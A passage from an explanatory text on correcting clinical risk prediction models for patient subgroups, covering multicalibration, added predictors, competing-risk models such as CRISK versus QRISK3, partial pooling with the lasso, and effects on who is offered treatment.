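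These results come from patients whose data the algorithm had not used. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports that Barda and colleagues kept 30% of the data for testing, but that all the data came from one Israeli health organisation, Clalit. The smallest subgroup Barda and colleagues allowed had 5,000 patients. The results are therefore strong evidence that the method works in large groups, but they provide no evidence about whether it works in a group of 400.

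*Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, addresses the first weakness. It uses multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement that only the average prediction in each group be correct, regardless of risk band, as in the example above. The researchers corrected models in one population and tested them in patients from another place and period, and in a second experiment that simulated the effects of migration. The average calibration error across subgroups was 71.8% lower than without the correction. Some of the benefit was probably lost in the new populations, but most of it remained.

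Revising a model is harder for smaller groups. Lett and colleagues predicted hospital admission from 160,016 emergency visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital, with groups defined by race, ethnicity and gender. When they corrected the model for each characteristic separately, the average calibration error in groups defined by a combination of characteristics fell from 8.3 to 7.4 percentage points at the Boston hospital and from 11.1 to 8.6 at the children's hospital. When they corrected it for the combinations directly, the error fell to 6.5 and 8.0. Overall AUCs changed by no more than 0.01.

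The remaining errors are far above the one-point tolerance, probably because the algorithm was partly fitting chance patterns. Lett and colleagues used half the visits for training and set the minimum size of a combination at 0.1%, so at the children's hospital a combination could qualify with about a dozen visits. With an admission rate of 16%, the observed frequency in a dozen visits has a standard error of about 11 points, which is too imprecise to justify adjusting predictions to within one point of it. Chance also inflates the measured error in small test groups, so the true errors are somewhat smaller than these figures.

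The usual theoretical measure of multicalibration error can hide a failure in a small group because it multiplies each group's error by the group's share of patients (*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, 2026). A group with 1% of the patients and an error of 20 percentage points contributes only 0.2 points. To compare groups fairly, researchers have to divide each group's contribution by its share of patients and look at the largest result.

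Unlike a change to a single intercept, these shifts can change how patients rank within a group. If predicted risk rises by 6 percentage points in the 5% to 10% band and by 1 point in the 10% to 15% band, a patient who moves from 9% to 15% now ranks above one who moves from 11% to 12%. The new ranking is an improvement if the shifts reflect real differences between the bands, but shifts that reflect chance introduce new errors.

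### Adding predictors and interactions

Adding a yes-or-no predictor for an illness gives patients who have it their own intercept, but researchers estimate that intercept together with all the other weights. Xu and colleagues did this when they added chronic kidney disease, rheumatoid arthritis and place of residence to their version of the Pooled Cohort Equations. They compared three models that included these predictors: one with a separate term for each of 299 locations, one that pulled the location effects towards their average, and one that used boosted trees.

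| Held-out patients | Original | Separate location terms | Shrunken location effects | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E/O ratio, kidney disease | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E/O ratio, rheumatoid arthritis | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| E/O ratio, no kidney disease | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| C-statistic, kidney disease | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| C-statistic, rheumatoid arthritis | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
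| Net benefit per 1,000 at a 10% threshold, kidney disease | 104.4 | 104.5 | 104.5 | 107.1 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 at a 10% threshold, rheumatoid arthritis | 62.0 | 65.9 | 63.2 | 64.3 |

(Xu and colleagues report observed over expected events. The table inverts their ratios.)

The original model underpredicted events by about a fifth in patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and adding one term largely corrected this. Ranking within the group hardly changed, as expected when every member receives the same addition. The largest gains in net benefit were 2.7 per 1,000 patients with kidney disease and 3.9 per 1,000 with arthritis. The paper's text gives 27 and 39, ten times the values its table implies.

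Xu and colleagues compared predicted and observed risks across many risk bands. In kidney patients, the model with separate location terms predicted the correct total but still failed this test (p = 0.004), while the boosted trees passed (p = 0.40). Trees can give age or cholesterol a different effect in kidney patients, which a single added term cannot do. Overfitting was a minor concern because about 76,000 training patients had kidney disease and 45,000 had arthritis.

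An interaction does the same thing for one predictor at a time. In the earlier blood pressure example, a term for people over 75 would estimate the difference of −0.15 between their weight per 10 mmHg and the pooled weight. With the same 400 patients and a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, the estimate would have a margin of error of about ±0.11. The term removes a squared error of 0.09 and adds 0.012 through estimation error. Adding an interaction for each of 20 predictors adds 0.24 and amounts to training a separate model. Interactions that researchers try and then drop also count towards the total estimation error.

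A predictor can meet a statistical standard for inclusion and still barely improve the subgroup's predictions. In *Cancer history as a predictor in cardiovascular risk scores*, Strongman, Herrett and colleagues (2022) refitted QRISK3 with a term for having survived cancer for a year, using records of 81,420 survivors and 413,547 people without cancer. QRISK3's developers include a yes-or-no predictor if it changes the event rate by more than 10% with a p-value below 0.01. Cancer history met this standard in men, where survivors' event rate was 16% higher, but not in women, where it was 7% higher. A history of blood cancer met it in both sexes, with rates 27% higher in men and 59% higher in women.

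QRISK3 ranked survivors about as well as other people, but it overestimated risk in the tenth of survivors with the highest predictions, by 12.0 percentage points in men and 7.7 in women. A term that raised every survivor's risk by the same factor would make that error worse. Strongman and colleagues let the term's effect vary with age, which could avoid this, but they did not test whether the extended model predicts better. They also followed everyone from one year after diagnosis, so the effect ten years later may be smaller.

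A new measurement can help more than another diagnosis code. *Segmental Glomerulosclerosis Subclassification in the Oxford Classification System (MEST-C)* (2026) added a detail from kidney biopsies to a tool that predicts the course of IgA nephropathy, an immune disease of the kidneys. The original tool greatly overestimated risk in the group with the highest predictions, and at thresholds between 40% and 50%, using it to decide whom to treat was worse than treating nobody. Adding the biopsy detail lowered the average five-year prediction in that group from 48.1% to 33.4%, much closer to the observed rate.

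For people with several illnesses, researchers must decide whether to add a separate term for each illness or a single summary score to the model. A score requires estimating fewer weights, but the Charlson index dates from 1987 and its points reflect the risk of dying within a year, not the risk of having a heart attack. In a Taiwanese study of lung disease patients that Church and colleagues reviewed, separate terms predicted better than a weighted score, but the study had 428,251 patients, enough to estimate many weights.

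### Rebuilding the model to count competing deaths

With enough data, researchers can re-estimate every weight. *Re-estimation improved the performance of two Framingham cardiovascular risk equations* compared this with recalibration in a national registry. The Pooled Cohort Equations had underestimated risk considerably. Recalibration helped, but re-estimation helped more and brought calibration close to perfect. Re-estimation does not help, however, if the model mishandles deaths from other causes, because the new weights will contain the same error.

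Livingstone and colleagues replaced the Cox model in QRISK3 with a Fine–Gray model, which keeps people who have died of other causes in the denominator and treats them as people who will never have the event. They built the new model, CRISK, from the general practice records of 989,732 women and 946,784 men, using the same predictors and interactions with age as QRISK3.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people aged 80, a Cox model estimates the risk in the second period as 50/500, or 10%, because it leaves out the 400 people who had died of other causes. A Fine–Gray model includes them, so its estimate is 50/900, or 5.6%. This gives the correct ten-year risk of 1 − 0.90 × 0.944, or 15%.

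A second version, CRISK-CCI, added the Charlson index in four categories (0, 1, 2, and 3 or more) to better predict death from other causes. With 14,150 cardiovascular events in women and 17,689 in men, neither version was likely to overfit much. However, the weights become harder to interpret, because a characteristic can lower the predicted risk of a heart attack by making an earlier death more likely.

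Calibration improved in the groups where QRISK3 had been worst. In older women, CRISK still overestimated risk somewhat, but less than QRISK3 did, and CRISK-CCI's calibration was excellent. In older men, CRISK and CRISK-CCI were accurate at lower predicted risks, but all three models overestimated risk at higher ones. In every Charlson group, QRISK3 overestimated most at high predicted risks and CRISK-CCI least. Livingstone and colleagues show these results as curves without E/O ratios, so the size of the improvement is hard to quantify.

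Ranking improved hardly at all, and in men CRISK-CCI made it worse:

| C-statistic | QRISK3 | CRISK | CRISK-CCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 75–84 | 0.613 | 0.614 | 0.616 |
| All men | 0.832 | 0.833 | 0.819 |
| Men aged 75–84 | 0.590 | 0.594 | 0.570 |
| Men, Charlson index 3 or more | 0.695 | 0.698 | 0.666 |

Livingstone and colleagues call the three models' discrimination similar, but the confidence intervals for all men under QRISK3 and CRISK-CCI do not overlap. One possible reason is that Harrell's C treats people who died of other causes as if they had left the study. A model that gives frail patients a lower cardiovascular risk because they may die of something else first could therefore have a lower C. That would not explain why discrimination did not also fall in women.

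The comparison also favours the new models because Livingstone and colleagues trained and tested them on random parts of the same database, while QRISK3 was developed on a different one. They ask for external validation of all the models before anyone relies on the difference. They also suggest that a measure of frailty might predict competing deaths better than the Charlson index does.

### Partial pooling

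Partial pooling gives each subgroup its own intercept or weights but pulls them towards the values for all patients. For an intercept, the calculation is the same as for shrinking a table of C-statistics. Suppose the true intercept corrections across a hospital's subgroups vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the estimated correction for a group of 400 patients is 0.54, partial pooling keeps 88% of it, which raises the group's average predicted risk from 20% to 28.7%. For a group of 40 with the same estimate, it keeps 43%, and the average rises only to 24.0%. This helps if the small group's result was mostly luck, but leaves part of a real error uncorrected if it was not.

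The same idea works for all the weights at once. Researchers write the subgroup's weights as the common weights plus departures, and penalise the departures:

minimise: prediction error in the subgroup + λ Σ |dⱼ|

Here dⱼ is the departure for predictor j. A larger λ sets more of the departures to exactly zero, so the subgroup's model differs from the pooled model only where the subgroup's data strongly support a difference.

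*Pretraining and the Lasso* (2024) offers a practical version:

1. Fit one lasso model to all patients. It gives every patient a pooled LP and selects a set of predictors.
2. Choose a number α between 0 and 1. (This is unrelated to the tolerance in multicalibration.)
3. Fit a second lasso to the subgroup, starting from (1 − α) times the pooled LP.
4. In this second fit, apply the normal penalty to predictors that the pooled model selected, and 1/α times that penalty to the others.

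At α = 1, the subgroup gets a separate model that uses nothing from the pooled one. At α = 0, the subgroup model starts with the full pooled LP and can adjust only the predictors already in it. At α = 0.5, it starts with half of each pooled weight, and predictors that the pooled model dropped are penalized twice as heavily. For example, if the pooled weight for blood pressure is 0.30, the subgroup weight starts at 0.15 and changes only if the subgroup's own data support it. Cross-validation within the subgroup can choose α, but the choice is unstable when there are few events. The method's developers say they have not proved that these formulas are the best possible.

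Xu and colleagues' results show that shrinkage does not always improve a model. Their model with shrunken location effects was the only revision that harmed calibration in the majority, people without kidney disease, where its E/O ratio was 0.94. They had already merged small locations until each had at least 3,000 patients, so shrinkage had little noise to remove. Pulling the effects towards their average should barely change the total number of predicted events, so the shortfall may have come from how the model set its baseline.

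### What happens to everyone else

A correction that applies only to the subgroup does not change other patients' predictions, but it can reveal an error in them. In the first 10,000-patient example, raising the subgroup's expected events from 80 to 120 moves the overall E/O ratio from 1.00 to 1.04. The ratio rises above 1.00 because the model was already predicting too many events in the other 9,600 patients, whose predictions also need a small correction.

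Re-estimating the weights changes the predictions for everyone and therefore changes who is offered treatment. Livingstone and colleagues compared the two models in their test data at NICE's threshold of 10%:

| | QRISK3 | CRISK-CCI |
|---|---|---|
| Women above the threshold | 79,825 | 73,029 |
| Cardiovascular events among them | 8,849 | 8,542 |
| Women treated to prevent one event | 36.1 | 34.2 |
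| Men above the threshold | 112,632 | 107,371 |
| Cardiovascular events among them | 11,620 | 11,272 |
| Men treated to prevent one event | 38.8 | 38.1 |

The last row for each sex assumes that everyone takes a statin and that it prevents a quarter of events. With CRISK-CCI, 6,796 fewer women would be treated than with QRISK3, and about 77 events that statins would have prevented would occur, or one for every 89 women not treated. The figures count only events during follow-up, which averaged about three years in the training data, so the benefit of treatment over ten years would be larger under either model. At a threshold of 20%, CRISK-CCI was slightly worse for men, with 27.1 treated to prevent one event compared with 26.5 under QRISK3, which is consistent with CRISK-CCI's weaker ranking of men.

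These net figures combine movements in both directions across the treatment threshold. CRISK-CCI put 43.6% of men with a QRISK3 risk between 10% and 12.5% below the threshold, and 22.2% of those between 7.5% and 10% above it. Women who gained an offer of treatment had a mean age of 58 and 40% of them smoked, while those who lost one had a mean age of 63 and 20% smoked. The revision was meant to correct the predicted risks of old and sick people, but it also changed the advice for many people in late middle age.

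Counting competing deaths may shift predicted risk in a different direction in other populations. Livingstone and colleagues cite a study in which a model that counted them moved more older Americans into a higher risk category but more older Europeans into a lower one.

Removing a predictor also changes who qualifies for treatment. ReachMD's *Evaluating the Impact of a Race-Neutral US FRAX Model* (2025) reports that when researchers dropped race from the American version of FRAX, more Black, Hispanic and Asian patients qualified for osteoporosis treatment and slightly fewer White patients did, with a net change of less than 5%. Eligibility alone does not show whether the new predictions are more accurate in any of these groups, which researchers would have to check by comparing the predictions with the fractures that occur.

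Every revised model therefore needs a new validation in held-out patients, including the groups where the original seemed to work as well as the one where it failed. Xu and colleagues checked all 299 of their locations. At a 10% threshold, each revised model had a higher net benefit than the original in more than half of the locations, but not in a large minority. Of the 14 locations with fewer than 1,000 test patients, 9 gained from the model with separate location terms. If the revision made no difference, a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five.
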